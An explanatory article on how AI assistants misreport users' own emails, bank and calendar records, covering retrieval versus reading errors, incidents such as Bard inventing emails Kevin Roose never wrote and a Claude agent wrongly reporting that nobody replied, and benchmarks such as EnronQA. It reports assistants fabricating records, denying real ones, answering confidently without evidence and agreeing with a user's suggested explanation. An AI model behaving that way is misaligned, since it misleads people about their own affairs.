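# When AI assistants misreport a user's own records

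## How an assistant answers from a person's records

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot can answer questions from a person's own records as well as from what their language models learned in training. A record is any item that the user or their organisation holds, such as an email, contract, calendar entry or card payment. People ask when a lease ends or what a colleague agreed to last week. They can also ask how much they spent on groceries, now that ChatGPT links to bank accounts. The assistant searches the records and passes some of what it finds to a language model, which writes the reply.

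Two different faults can cause a reply to misstate the user's records. In a *retrieval failure*, the record that holds the answer never reaches the model. In a *reading error*, the model receives the right record but still gives a wrong answer. Better search would fix only retrieval failures. The user usually cannot tell which fault occurred, because they see only the wrong answer.

Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first retrieves text and a language model then answers from it. *Grounding* is the broader term for basing an answer on supplied records rather than on training or guesswork. Microsoft tells Copilot users that grounding improves accuracy, but that they should still review the sources before acting on an answer.

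### The dentist's bill

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant in early December what they paid their dentist this year. The records hold four relevant entries: payments of $120 in February, $120 in June and $85 in October, and a refund of $40 in November. The answer is 120 + 120 + 85 − 40, or $285. If the $85 payment is left out, the total is $200. If the assistant overlooks the refund, the total is $325. Both look like ordinary figures for a year of dental work, and a user who has forgotten the October visit has no reason to doubt the $200 total.

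A model almost certainly learned the capital of Germany in training, because countless web pages give it, and anyone can check the answer. The dentist's records are private, so the model can't answer from training. *EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on office email instead of Wikipedia for this reason. Only someone with access to the accounts can check the total, and that is normally the person who asked because they did not want to add it up.

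Personal records also change from day to day, so a total that was correct may be wrong a few days later. Plaid, whose software links ChatGPT to banks, explains in its guide *Transaction states* that a card charge typically stays pending for one to five business days and that its amount can change before it posts. Some pending charges, such as a hotel's deposit hold, disappear without posting. Even a posted entry can change after a refund.

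Finally, many questions need every relevant record, but ordinary search aims to find one good passage. The dentist question needs all four entries, while "When is my next appointment?" needs only one email. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for the youngest candidate in a pile of CVs, where the answer may be wrong unless the model receives every CV. The chance of finding every entry falls quickly as the number of entries grows. If a search finds any given entry 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it finds all four dentist entries about 81% of the time. For a question with 50 relevant entries, it finds them all only about 8% of the time.

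### Permission, connector and query

An assistant needs the user's permission before it can search or read their mailbox, file store or account. It does this through a software link called a *connector*. To set one up, the user typically signs in to the outside service and approves the access. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may also ask for approval before it reads anything, and its permission settings cannot widen the access the user granted when connecting the app.

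The connector therefore limits every answer that follows. If the user paid for the October visit with a card that they never linked, no later step can recover the $85. A linked account can also have gaps. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the help page for its bank connections, gives the example of a bank that shares balances but not a full transaction history. The history may also cover only a short period. Plaid's *Transactions*, a reference for developers, lists a default of 90 days, which an app can raise to 730 when it first requests the data. An app that kept the default and first connected in early December would receive only the October payment and the November refund, so it would calculate the year's dental bill as $45.

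Claude can detect that a Gmail message has an attachment but cannot read the attachment, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. If the dentist sends receipts as PDF files, the assistant can find the right message but not the amount.

Next, the assistant has to turn the question into a search. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a Gmail search tool for AI systems that requires the assistant to convert ordinary questions into Gmail's search syntax, which has operators for sender, date, exact phrase and so on. A search for "dentist" since 1 January would miss receipts from a practice that trades as Harbour Oral Health and never uses the word. By default, the tool also skips drafts, spam and trash.

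An empty result is thus weak evidence that no matching record exists. *ScalableRAG* (2026), a RAG system that adds exact searching and counting across a whole collection, instructs its model to treat zero matches as a likely sign of a bad search pattern and to try at least three different strategies before drawing a conclusion.

Some assistants search a prepared copy of a user's records instead of the source. OpenAI says that when an organisation turns on syncing for an app, ChatGPT can index the contents in advance, which makes retrieval faster. Without syncing, ChatGPT sends a one-time request to the source. OpenAI says an ordinary personal connection to Gmail or Google Drive does not automatically create a synced index. An index can be out of date, while a live search is current but depends on the source's search tool. Connected bank data also lags behind the source. Plaid typically checks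 for new transactions between one and four times a day, so, as Plaid notes, a payment can appear on the bank's statement before it appears in the connected data.

### Ranking, cutting and reading

A search can return far more text than the language model can use, so the system ranks the results and keeps the best. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline. Software splits the documents into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk and the question into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system picks the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. A second model reorders those chunks, and only the top few go to the language model.

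Each step can lose the answer. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, a chunk about typhoons referred to the Philippines only as "the country", so the search scored it low for a question about the Philippines. In another, the search found a defendant's prison sentence, but the reranker placed it below the cut-off, and the model replied that the context did not mention it. The same can happen with dental records, because a marketing email about teeth whitening resembles a question about dentists more than a receipt that reads only "follow-up, $85" does.

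The cut-off also limits how many records an answer can cover. If a system keeps the top *k* chunks and each holds one payment, no answer can cover more than *k* payments, however good the ranking. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) formally describes the tradeoff in choosing *k*. When *k* is much smaller than the true number of items, the count can fall far below the real total, while a larger *k* brings in irrelevant text and soon exceeds the model's input limit. Plain connectors also limit how much they return. Google's Gmail tool returns 20 threads by default and at most 50 per page, with a token for fetching the next page, so an assistant that stops after the first default page is in effect using *k* = 20. The tool supplies snippets, and the assistant must open a thread to get the full messages.

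The error in a sum is easy to calculate. Missing the $85 payment lowers the total by $85, and missing the $40 refund raises it by $40. An assistant that misses both reports $240, which is closer to the correct total of $285 than the $200 it would report if it missed only the payment.

The model can misread the entries even when it has all of them. In Plaid's format for bank data, money leaving an account is positive and a refund is negative, the reverse of what many people expect from a statement. A model that drops the minus sign and counts the refund as a fourth payment gets $365.

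### Calculation and the written answer

The model can add up the figures itself or have ordinary code do it. Anthropic offers developers a method in which Claude writes a Python program that fetches and processes the data, and only the program's final output returns to the model. Koshorek and colleagues use a language model to extract the same fields from every document into a database in advance, and later to translate each question into a database query.

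Code adds exactly, but only the entries it receives. Given two payments and the refund, it will correctly compute $200, whether or not those are the right entries. If the individual entries never pass through the model's context, the model cannot detect that one "dental" payment went to a vet. Similarly, if the model misreads an amount while building a database table, every later answer that uses that amount will be wrong.

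The model then writes the reply, often with links to its sources. Anthropic says that Claude cites the emails it used, so the user can open and check them. For bank data, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may cite" the relevant source data. Such links help a user check the entries that an answer includes. In the case of the $200 answer, they would lead to two real payments and a real refund, but not to the missing payment.

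### Kinds of error

The kinds of error below describe what is wrong with an answer. They leave open which step failed.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | In the dentist example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented record | The answer describes an item that does not exist | A $60 payment for an X-ray in March |
| Wrong record | The item is real but does not fit the question | A check-up from last year |
| Misread record | The item is the right one but the answer misstates its contents | The $85 payment becomes $58 |
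| False absence | The answer denies that a record exists when one does | No payments to a dentist this year |
| Wrong total | The sum or count does not match the full set of items | $200 or $325 |
| Out-of-date record | The answer rests on an old version of the records | $325, from data that predates the refund |

Different kinds of error can show the user the same figure, as the two appearances of $325 suggest. The search may have missed the refund, which would be a retrieval failure. The model may have received the refund and left it out, which would be a reading error. Or the connector may have last fetched the account before the refund arrived. To tell these cases apart, someone has to know which entries reached the model and how up to date they were.

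Duplicates also produce wrong totals. OpenAI lists duplicate pending transactions among the reasons a spending breakdown may look inaccurate. If the June payment counts once as pending and again as posted, the reported dental total rises to $405. A model can also mistake the two genuine $120 payments for one duplicated payment and report $165.

One kind of invented record is *input hallucination*, in which the model describes a file, tool or tool result that it never received. Leung and colleagues show an error similar to false absence, in which an answer stated that a company raised no funds in December 2018, although the retrieved text covered 2018 without mentioning fundraising. The model should have replied that the documents did not settle the question.

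### Correctness, faithfulness and abstention

An answer is *correct* when it agrees with the user's full records, and *faithful* when it agrees with the records the model received. If the model receives only the two $120 payments and the refund, an answer of $200 is faithful but incorrect. If it receives the three payments without the refund and adds them wrongly to get $285, the answer is correct by luck but unfaithful. If it receives all four entries and answers $325, the answer is neither correct nor faithful.

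The terms "correctness" and "faithfulness" come from work on question answering. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) judges correctness by whether an answer meets the user's need for information, and faithfulness by whether it is based on the supplied text. Faithfulness includes *abstention*, which means saying that the available records do not settle the question. Answering anyway is often worse than giving no answer. Microsoft warns that Copilot may give a more general answer when it finds no relevant source that it can access. For the dentist question, that could be a paragraph on what check-ups usually cost.

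*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of "faithful", under which a citation is faithful only if the cited document influenced the statement. If a model says Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then cites a document that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful. The distinction probably matters less for a dentist's bill, because the model learned nothing about the bill in training, but it could matter when an assistant remembers a figure from an earlier conversation.

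Deciding when to abstain is hard when the question asks for a total. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that does not require the true answer. Under this test, context is sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. But two payments and a refund support a total of $200 quite well. The paper classes incomplete information as insufficient, but nothing in those three entries shows that a fourth exists.

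Any signs of missing records appear outside the entries, such as an unopened second page of search results or the last sync time that ChatGPT displays for connected accounts. An assistant that has this information can still answer. For example, it can report $200 as the net of two payments and a refund, and add that one of the user's linked cards last updated in September.

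## Three reported errors about personal mail and documents

The dentist example lists every entry in advance, so the source of a wrong total is easy to identify. Someone who catches an assistant making a real error has to work backwards from the answer, using whatever records they can open themselves. In three incidents between 2023 and 2026, users varied widely in how far they traced the error.

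### The email that Kevin Roose never wrote

In September 2023 Google released "Extensions" that connected its chatbot Bard to a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive and to services such as Maps and YouTube. Google said Bard could now find relevant information even when it was spread across several of these tools. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, tried the feature on his own Gmail.

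Roose asked Bard what his email revealed about his character. According to the newsletter AIPressRoom, Bard answered that he tended to worry about the future, and quoted an email in which he supposedly described himself as "stressed about work" and "afraid of failing". Roose had sent no such email. Bard linked to a newsletter he had received about a biography of Elon Musk, but it did not contain the quoted sentence. AIPressRoom suggests that Bard misinterpreted a quotation in the Musk newsletter and made up an email from it. That is plausible, but Roose could not check this because he could open the newsletter but not see what text the search had passed to the model.

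If the model received the newsletter, two steps went wrong. The search for evidence of Roose's state of mind returned a message he had not written. The model then attributed words to him that the message did not contain, so the answer was unfaithful to its source as well as incorrect. Better search alone might not have helped, because the mailbox may not have contained any email in which Roose confessed a fear. If it did not, the model should have abstained, which the question made harder by assuming there was something to find.

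Bard made up another email, in which Roose complained that he was not "cut out to be a successful investor". It also repeatedly got airline information wrong and invented a train. Marketing AI Institute's *Google Releases Bard Extensions, But New Features Fall Flat* notes that Roose found Bard could manage some simple tasks, but he called the overall result "a bit of a mess".

Jack Krawczyk, who ran Bard at Google, responded that Extensions was still experimental. According to Business Insider's *I tried Google's new Bard Extensions feature*, a Google spokesperson told the Times that the feature was mostly limited to retrieving and summarising information, not analysing it, and that users still needed some trial and error.

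This is a fair answer to part of the complaint. Working out someone's anxieties from their inbox is analysis, which Google had not promised Bard could do. But Bard also failed to quote emails accurately, which is retrieval. Other reviewers had trouble with simpler requests. In Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself*, a reporter asked Bard for the oldest email in 20 years of correspondence with a friend, and it returned one from 2021. Finding the oldest email requires searching the whole mailbox. Bard also flagged spam about printer ink as a message that might need a prompt response. Spyscape's *Barder Than You Think* found that Bard invented extra items whenever it worked with a list, and that the only practical use for the Gmail and Docs extensions was summarising one file at a time.

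### A fact-checking button that did not cover Gmail

Google released a "double-check" button for fact-checking on the same day as Extensions. Krawczyk told Gizmodo that people commonly complained that language models were not much use in daily life and that they made things up. Google meant Extensions to address the first complaint and the button to address the second.

When a user pressed the button, Bard looked for web pages that supported or contradicted each statement in its reply. It turned supported sentences green and doubtful ones brown. In Platformer's test, the button correctly flagged a claim that Radiohead had won nine Brit Awards. The band had won none.

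The button that Google offered as a guard against invented answers was not available for answers from Gmail. Platformer reported that Extensions had no such button, and Spyscape found that it disappeared when an extension was in use. The people most exposed to invented emails therefore could not use it.

Adding the button to Gmail answers would probably have achieved little, because it compared statements with the public web, which can't confirm what Roose wrote in a private email. A useful check would have needed to compare the answer with his mailbox. Roose had only the link, which was enough here because he opened it and knew what he had written. A link to a real item can reassure a user even when the item does not support the claim.

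### The reply in message 28

The error in June 2026 was of nearly the opposite kind, since the assistant denied that a real email existed. The assistant was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for having Claude carry out tasks with a person's files and apps. (Anthropic has since merged it into the main Claude chat window, as Jalloh (2026), in *What Happened to Cowork in Claude, and Why*, explains.)

Livain (2026), in *Claude Cowork said nobody replied. The reply was message 28*, describes an agent that compared a list of open tasks with the user's email every day. It ticked off a task if someone had replied and otherwise flagged it as still waiting. One morning it reported that a thread had received no reply, although the other party had replied days earlier, in the last of the thread's 28 messages.

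The search had found the right thread, but for long threads the connector returned only a preview containing the oldest few messages. The agent saw no recent reply in the preview and concluded, without opening the full thread, that none had come.

Suppose the preview held three messages. It would show all of a three-message thread, including the latest reply, but in a thread of 28 it would hide 25 messages, always including the newest. Someone who tested the routine on a few short threads would see no problem. The fault would appear only in long threads, where a missed reply may well matter more.

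This was a retrieval failure that produced a false absence. The example is awkward, though, because "the record" could mean the thread or the message. A log that listed only matching threads would show a successful search, even though the model never received the last message, which it needed to tell who spoke last.

Livain argues that the agent reasoned correctly from an incomplete view and that the tool was to blame. That seems too generous to the agent, because the first few messages of a thread cannot show that nobody replied later. If the agent could tell that it had only a preview, it should have opened the thread or said that it had not seen the latest messages. If the connector gave no sign that the preview was partial, the connector is more to blame. Livain's account does not make clear which was the case.

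Livain fixed the problem with truncated previews by writing a rule that the agent must open a thread in full and read the last message before deciding the thread's status. Livain also extended the agent's search period to seven days, so that a reply would not fall outside it after a weekend or a few days of travel. Neither change required a new model, which supports Livain's view that the workflow was at fault. However, a more careful model might have opened the thread without being told to, and a user who has never been misled by a preview has no reason to write such a rule.

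### Someone else's finances, or nobody's

In September 2026 an assistant called Instinct showed a user financial details that were not theirs. The user's screenshots recorded the details but could not show where they came from.

There are at least two explanations. The system may have passed the model another customer's records, which would be a leak. The model may have reported those records accurately, in which case the fault would lie in the permissions or the search. Or the model may have received no such records and made the details up, which would be an input hallucination. Both would look the same on the screen, since a model can invent a payment with a believable date, shop and amount.

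A leak would mean that a stranger had received a real person's financial details, and the company would have to find out who else was affected. An invention would expose nobody, but it would give the user good reason to distrust the assistant's other answers. The details may also have come from something in the user's own files, such as a bank statement sent to the wrong address.

The company could distinguish these cases by checking which records its system gave the model for that reply. The user has much weaker tests, such as asking the same question in a new conversation, since invented details often change between attempts while stored ones tend to stay the same. This test isn't conclusive, because an assistant with a memory feature might repeat its own invention, and a company might fix a leak before the second attempt.

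Asking the assistant to explain its error is even less reliable. A ChatGPT user named Liz received text that seemed to belong to someone else's conversation. When she suggested that the service had mixed up her account with another, ChatGPT appeared to admit it. Daily Dot, which examined the case, thought the admission was probably a hallucination too, because ChatGPT tends to agree with what users suggest. The site also found no record of the described symposium with the two people named in the text. This makes it more likely that ChatGPT invented the text, though a small or private event might leave no public record.

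### How much one user's report can prove

A single report can prove that an error happens, and it may also explain how if the user can see enough of the process. Livain knew what the search returned and could compare it with the full thread, so the explanation is fairly secure. Roose could establish that the email did not exist and that the linked newsletter did not contain the quotation, but any account of how Bard produced them is a guess. The Instinct screenshots do not even show which kind of fault occurred.

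None of the three reports shows how often such errors happen. Livain ran the check every day but doesn't say how many threads the agent judged. If it judged 20 threads a day for 90 days, one error would be a rate of 1 in 1,800. That rate counts only the error Livain noticed. If the agent wrongly reported silence in five other threads and nobody checked, the true rate would be six times as high.

Published cases can make errors seem more or less common than they are. People write about strange failures and seldom about an assistant finding the right email, which makes errors look common. But when an assistant wrongly says a record doesn't exist, the user sees nothing odd, so many of these errors are probably never discovered. Estimating an error rate requires a fixed set of questions with known answers, as in the EnronQA tests.

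### Gmail's assistant in 2026

Google renamed Bard Gemini in February 2024, and Gemini is now built into Gmail. In January 2026 Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced free summaries of long email threads and, for subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans, answers to questions about the whole inbox. Its examples included asking for the name of a plumber who had quoted for a bathroom renovation the year before. In April Google brought inbox questions to Workspace, its service for organisations. Google's *Search faster and smarter with AI Overviews in Gmail search* (2026) suggested asking which milestones a team had agreed for a project.

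The sample question about the plumber is easier than the one about milestones. One email may be enough to identify the plumber, but the milestones may be scattered across several threads, and a later message may have changed them. Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* describes ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, so the search has to find those messages before the model writes an answer.

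In *I Tried Gemini For My Email. Here's Why I Don't Trust It*, a reviewer for the technology site SlashGear asked Gemini about their most recent FedEx package. Gemini described shipments from the previous year and missed more than two dozen FedEx emails that had arrived within a single week. The old details were accurate, including the tracking number. According to Android Authority, Gmail's inbox answers now include citations that open the source email, but in a case like this one the citation would open a genuine FedEx message, and the user would have to notice its date to catch the error.

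Google has also made its summaries harder to avoid. On 10 November 2026, it began turning on thread summaries by default for all adult Workspace users, according to *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026). *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail* (Ellis, 2026) points out that summaries appear whether or not the user asks for them. People can turn them off through Gmail's "smart features" setting, but they also lose older features, including the automatic sorting of mail into tabs.

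A summary that nobody requested may be easier to trust than a chatbot's answer, because it looks like part of the mail program. emailexpert's *Your Inbox Shouldn’t Hallucinate Flight Changes* describes a flight card that Gmail placed above a booking email. The card showed a departure at 1:15 pm, with 3:20 pm crossed out as if the airline had changed the schedule. It also moved the arrival from 6:40 pm to 2:40 pm. The change was false, but the traveller at first thought the card came from the airline. The mismatch between the two changes was a clue, since the departure was about two hours earlier and the arrival four, but few people would work that out while checking when to leave for the airport.

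Google's AI Inbox picks out tasks and topics it flags as important. In Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026), Brady Snyder credits it with finding a parking warning inside an email with a vague subject line, but warns against relying on it for important dates or tasks. AI Inbox covers only mail in Gmail's Primary tab, and its lists sometimes looked bare. When Snyder and a partner received the same email, it sometimes highlighted the email for only one of them.

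## Questions over a mailbox: the EnronQA tests

To measure an error rate, researchers need mailboxes they are free to read, but few people would share theirs. For about twenty years, researchers have used the mailboxes of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published them in 2003 as part of an investigation into western energy markets.

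### From Enron's inboxes to half a million questions

Ryan and colleagues released EnronQA in May 2025. They started from a 2015 version of the mailboxes, with 517,401 emails from 150 people. They removed 289,303 near-identical copies and 35,339 emails that appeared in full inside another email. A quality filter then removed 89,246 more, including any with fewer than 50 or more than 1,000 words. Smaller filters removed offensive messages and mail in other languages. The final collection has 103,638 emails, about a fifth of the original number.

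This cleaning made the mailboxes easier to search than real ones. Near-identical emails, such as a weather service's daily forecasts, are the ones an assistant would most easily confuse, yet a user who asks about Tuesday's forecast needs Tuesday's email. The length filter removes replies such as "Yes, Thursday works", unless they quote enough of the earlier thread to reach 50 words.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote each question from a single email, and the question then had to pass four checks:

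- Given the question and ten similar emails, a model had to pick the email that answered it.
- Llama and a second model, Mixtral, had to give the same answer after reading the email. Llama's answer became the answer key.
- Neither model could reach that answer without the email.
- Llama had to rate the question as good under a list of written rules.

The system rewrote questions that failed and tried again, so each one took between 10 and 50 calls to a language model. It produced 528,304 questions. People checked only small samples. On 20 test questions, for example, the quality rating agreed with human ratings 85% of the time.

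The first check produces very detailed questions. One sample question asked when Jeff Dasovich, an Enron employee, had forwarded an email to a colleague. The rewritten version added the email's subject line and the file name of its attachment. Someone who remembered both could probably find the email without an assistant. The second check removes questions that two models answer differently, which probably excludes many emails that are hard to understand.

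The detail helps simple search methods. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks emails by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It placed the right email among its top five results for 87.5% of questions, even though it searched all 150 people's mail at once. Given those results, GPT-4o answered 81.2% of questions correctly, the best score in the 2025 tests. Without any emails, models scored below 5%.

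A second search method, ColBERTv2, found the right email, meaning the one the question was written from, for only 54.1% of questions, yet GPT-4o still answered 74.9% correctly. It must therefore have answered at least 20.8% of the questions correctly without that email. Guessing can't explain that many correct answers, so other emails, such as forwarded copies, probably contained the same facts.

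### Why EnronQA has no counting questions

One quality rule bars questions that need counting or arithmetic. A question may ask for a percentage stated in an email, but not how many recipients the email had. Ryan and colleagues don't explain the rule, but it fits the rest of their design. Each question must have its answer in one email, and a count that a user would care about usually spans several. Llama also wrote the answer key, so any miscount would put an error in the key.

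As a result, EnronQA cannot include a question like the one about the year's dental bill. It measures how well an assistant finds one email and reports one fact from it, which is probably among the easier tasks people give an assistant with access to their mailbox.

### The same questions in different words

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used 400 EnronQA questions, each about a different email, from the inboxes of 99 people. For each question, they searched only that person's inbox, which held between 41 and 1,023 emails, and passed the top five results to a language model. Another model, gpt-5.4, graded the answers. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra answered 371 of the 400 original questions correctly (92.8%). GPT-4o's score of 81.2% isn't directly comparable because it came from a search of everyone's mail.

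Chen and colleagues then had one model reword each question in several styles and a second model check that the information requested stayed the same. An indirect version of "When does the lease end?" might be "I can't work out from the email when the lease ends." A verbose version puts the question in the middle of a rambling account of the user's day.

The tests compared three search methods. BM25 matches words. SPLADE also matches words, but it learns how much weight to give each one and adds related words. BGE-M3 compares embeddings. The table shows how much some of the rewordings changed gpt-5.6-terra's accuracy, in percentage points.

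| Style of question | BM25 | BGE-M3 | SPLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | −2.3 | −3.8 | −3.2 |
| Verbose | −26.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −3.2 | −1.0 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

The 26-point drop on verbose questions is mostly a retrieval failure. Every extra word gives BM25 another chance to match the wrong email. Chen and colleagues took the questions for which BM25 had originally found the right email and sorted them by how much padding the verbose version added. BM25 still found the email for 95.7% of the questions in the quarter with the least padding, but for only 44.6% in the quarter with the most.

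SPLADE avoids most of this damage, and much of the remaining loss comes from how the model handles emails it did receive. With verbose wording, SPLADE missed only one more email overall, but the number of correct answers fell by 12. With indirect wording, it missed seven more emails, and correct answers fell by 13. Even if every missed email had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model's handling of the emails it received would have accounted for 11 of the 12 answers lost with verbose wording and six of the 13 lost with indirect wording.

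Questions in four varieties of English also lowered accuracy when the system used SPLADE, by 3.9 points for Indian English, 2.7 for both Nigerian and Black South African English, and 2.6 for Singapore English. As with indirect questions, accuracy fell even when the search found the right email. Chen and colleagues describe the test as a deliberate worst case because the software that reworded the questions applied each dialect's grammatical features as heavily as possible. The evidence for the smaller losses is weaker than it looks, since the analysis doesn't correct for testing so many rewordings. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, showed no significant loss from any of the four dialects.

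Rewording did more harm in two further tests, in which AI agents had to carry out tasks with software tools. Indirect requests cut the success rate from 52.4% to 29.9% in one test, and formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent used no tool from 0.4% to 12.2% in the other. Those tasks involve actions such as changing a record, so the results are only weak evidence about misreported mail. But an assistant with a connector also has to decide to search, and it has no records to answer from if it doesn't.

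### When the email never reached the model

Chen and colleagues know which email each question came from, so they can separate retrieval failures from reading errors by checking whether that email was among the five the model received.

They applied this test to gpt-5.6-terra's answers with SPLADE, covering the original questions and ten style rewordings but not the dialects. Of about 4,340 answers, 355 were wrong. Retrieval failures accounted for 237 of these, or two-thirds, because the email never reached the model. The model had received the email in the other 118 cases.

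The model seldom warned the user that anything was missing. In 176 of the 237 cases (74.3%), it answered confidently anyway. It reported the fact as absent in 55 cases and hedged in 6. The confident wrong answers made up about 4% of all answers in the analysis.

The 237 cases include only wrong answers, so they can't show whether confidence was ever justified. The totals for the original questions allow a rough estimate. SPLADE missed the email for 26 of the 400 questions. The model gave 29 wrong answers, nine with the email and 20 without it. It must therefore have answered the other six of the 26 correctly, perhaps because another email in the inbox contained the same fact. If the model was confident in 74.3% of the 20 wrong answers, it gave a confident wrong answer to about 15 of the 26 questions, or 57%.

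The error rate depended heavily on whether the search found the right email. The model got 9 of 374 original questions wrong (2.4%) when it had that email and 20 of 26 wrong (77%) when it didn't.

The 237 cases include repeats, because the same question can appear up to 11 times, once in its original form and once for each rewording. If the same 20 questions failed in every version, they would account for 220 of the cases. The 74.3% may therefore be based on a few dozen questions, and a different set could give a noticeably different figure.

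The grading also treats all 237 answers as equally wrong, including the 55 in which the model reported the fact as absent. That is harsh if the model said only that the emails it had received did not contain the answer, because abstaining was the best response available. If it instead told the user that no such email existed, it made the same kind of error as the Claude agent that missed the reply in message 28. The published categories don't distinguish between these two responses.

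### Did the instructions push the model to answer?

Some of the confidence could come from the instructions. Chen and colleagues told the model to answer in one sentence and to use only the emails provided. Restricting it to the emails should discourage guessing, but the one-sentence limit leaves little room to explain what is missing. EnronQA's original prompt puts more pressure on the model to answer, since the instruction is simply to write the answer, which implies that there is one.

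Chen and colleagues do not print their full prompt, so it is unclear whether they told the model it could decline to answer. The model reported the fact as absent 55 times, so the instructions can't have ruled out that response entirely. Rerunning the same 237 cases with explicit permission to abstain would show how much of the 74.3% is due to the prompt.

The labels are also uncertain, because a language model, claude-opus-5, assigned them after reading the question, the answer key, the response and the retrieved emails. One of the researchers then reviewed the 118 reading errors and changed 23 of the labels, nearly one in five. Nobody did a similar review of the 237 retrieval failures. Still, telling a confident answer from "the emails do not say" is easier than choosing between several kinds of reading error. Confident answers would fall below half of the retrieval failures only if the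 model had mislabelled at least 58 of the 176, which seems unlikely.

### When the model had the email

The 118 wrong answers given with the right email fall into six groups.

| What was wrong | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content that the email did not support | 54 | 46% |
| Answer taken from another retrieved email | 24 | 20% |
| Faulty answer key or overly strict grading | 21 | 18% |
| Incomplete answer | 13 | 11% |
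| Wrong type of answer, such as a name instead of a time | 4 | 3% |
| Fact reported as absent | 2 | 2% |

The largest group includes wrong values and true statements attached to the wrong person or event. For example, an assistant might answer that Raj approved a budget when, according to an email, Ann approved it and Raj asked for changes. Every word of that answer appears in the email, so a user who skims the source might not notice the mistake.

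In 24 cases the model made a wrong-record error, accurately reporting a fact from one of the other four emails. A link to the source would open a real email containing the stated fact, as with the old FedEx shipments that Gemini described. The search contributes to these errors by supplying four other emails that resemble the question. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, also separates retrieval errors from reading errors. It similarly points out that the retrieval system also determines how the evidence is presented, so it is often partly responsible when a model misreads that evidence.

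Removing the 21 cases of faulty answer keys or strict grading, which were not the model's mistakes, leaves 97 reading errors. Chen and colleagues had no such category for the 237 retrieval failures. Some of those may also have faulty answer keys, so the two-to-one split is approximate.

Rewording changed the kinds of error as well as their number. In 44 of the 118 cases, the model answered the original question correctly but failed when it was reworded. Only four of those 44 answers came from another email, compared with 20 of the other 74. All the answers of the wrong type, and both false reports that a fact was absent, came after a rewording. In these cases the model seems to have misunderstood the question more than the email.

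### Facts scattered over many records

Each EnronQA question can be answered from one email. In *PersonaBench*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistants could piece together facts about a user. They used a language model to invent people and write their conversations, chats with an AI assistant and purchase histories. The test had 582 questions about 15 of these people. The records mostly hint at the answers. For example, one character says he has been relaxing to film scores and that Hans Zimmer's work is incredible, and the assistant has to infer that Zimmer is his favourite artist.

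In the main test, which mixed relevant and irrelevant records, the best search method, BGE-M3, found only 32.5% of the records needed. The same method found the right email for 88.8% of Chen and colleagues' original questions. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that good results on questions about one detailed email don't carry over to questions that rely on scattered hints.

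Even when Tan and colleagues gave the models exactly the right records, the models' answers contained only 43% to 50% of the correct items, so better search would not have been enough. With ordinary search, the best combination reached 28%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise facts that the records only implied. The test itself may also explain some of the low scores, since a careful human reader could miss some of the fainter hints. The four models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, were old by late 2026, so these scores are not a guide to current assistants.

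PersonaBench also includes preferences that change, such as a person losing interest in romantic films, but there was less than a 1% chance that a later conversation would update an earlier preference. Tan and colleagues published only relative scores for how well models handled updates. These show that GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini, but not how often either gave an outdated answer.

*P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how models handle changing facts, using invented messages and calendars for 100 people. The researchers gave the models the records, so a failed search could not explain the errors. Lower-cost current models scored below 60% on questions about how a person's situation had changed. In 81% of the failed answers to these questions, the model left out a required fact about the current situation.

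Answers in the same test varied between attempts. A stronger model scored 75.5% across all question types, but it earned full credit in all three attempts on only 34.7% of the questions. A user who gets a correct answer once therefore can't assume that the assistant would answer the same question correctly the next day.

### What the mailbox tests leave out

EnronQA bans questions that require counting, so it doesn't test totals, but Chen and colleagues' results include a hint of how models might do on them. They labelled 45 of the 400 questions (11%) as "aggregation", which presumably means gathering several details from one email. The model answered 80% of these correctly, its lowest score for any type of question. The aggregation questions accounted for nine of the model's 29 errors before any rewording.

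Other tests do include calculations. *The ReQAP System for Question Answering over Personal Information* (2025) uses 3,500 complex questions about 20 invented people, each with about 40,000 recorded events. One of its two scores allows numbers within 10% of the right answer, so any total from about $257 to $313 would count as correct for the $285 dental bill. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of workplace assistants, includes a question about the percentage of each sender's emails that are unread.

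EnronQA also has no questions whose correct answer is that something doesn't exist. Llama wrote every question from an email that contained the answer, so "nobody replied" is never correct. Under this scoring, a model loses nothing by always answering, but it loses a point whenever it abstains, even if the search has failed. The quality rules also bar questions about who sent or received a message. EnronQA doesn't test the job the agent was doing when it checked whether anyone had replied to a thread. Other researchers have deliberately removed files to study how models respond to missing records.

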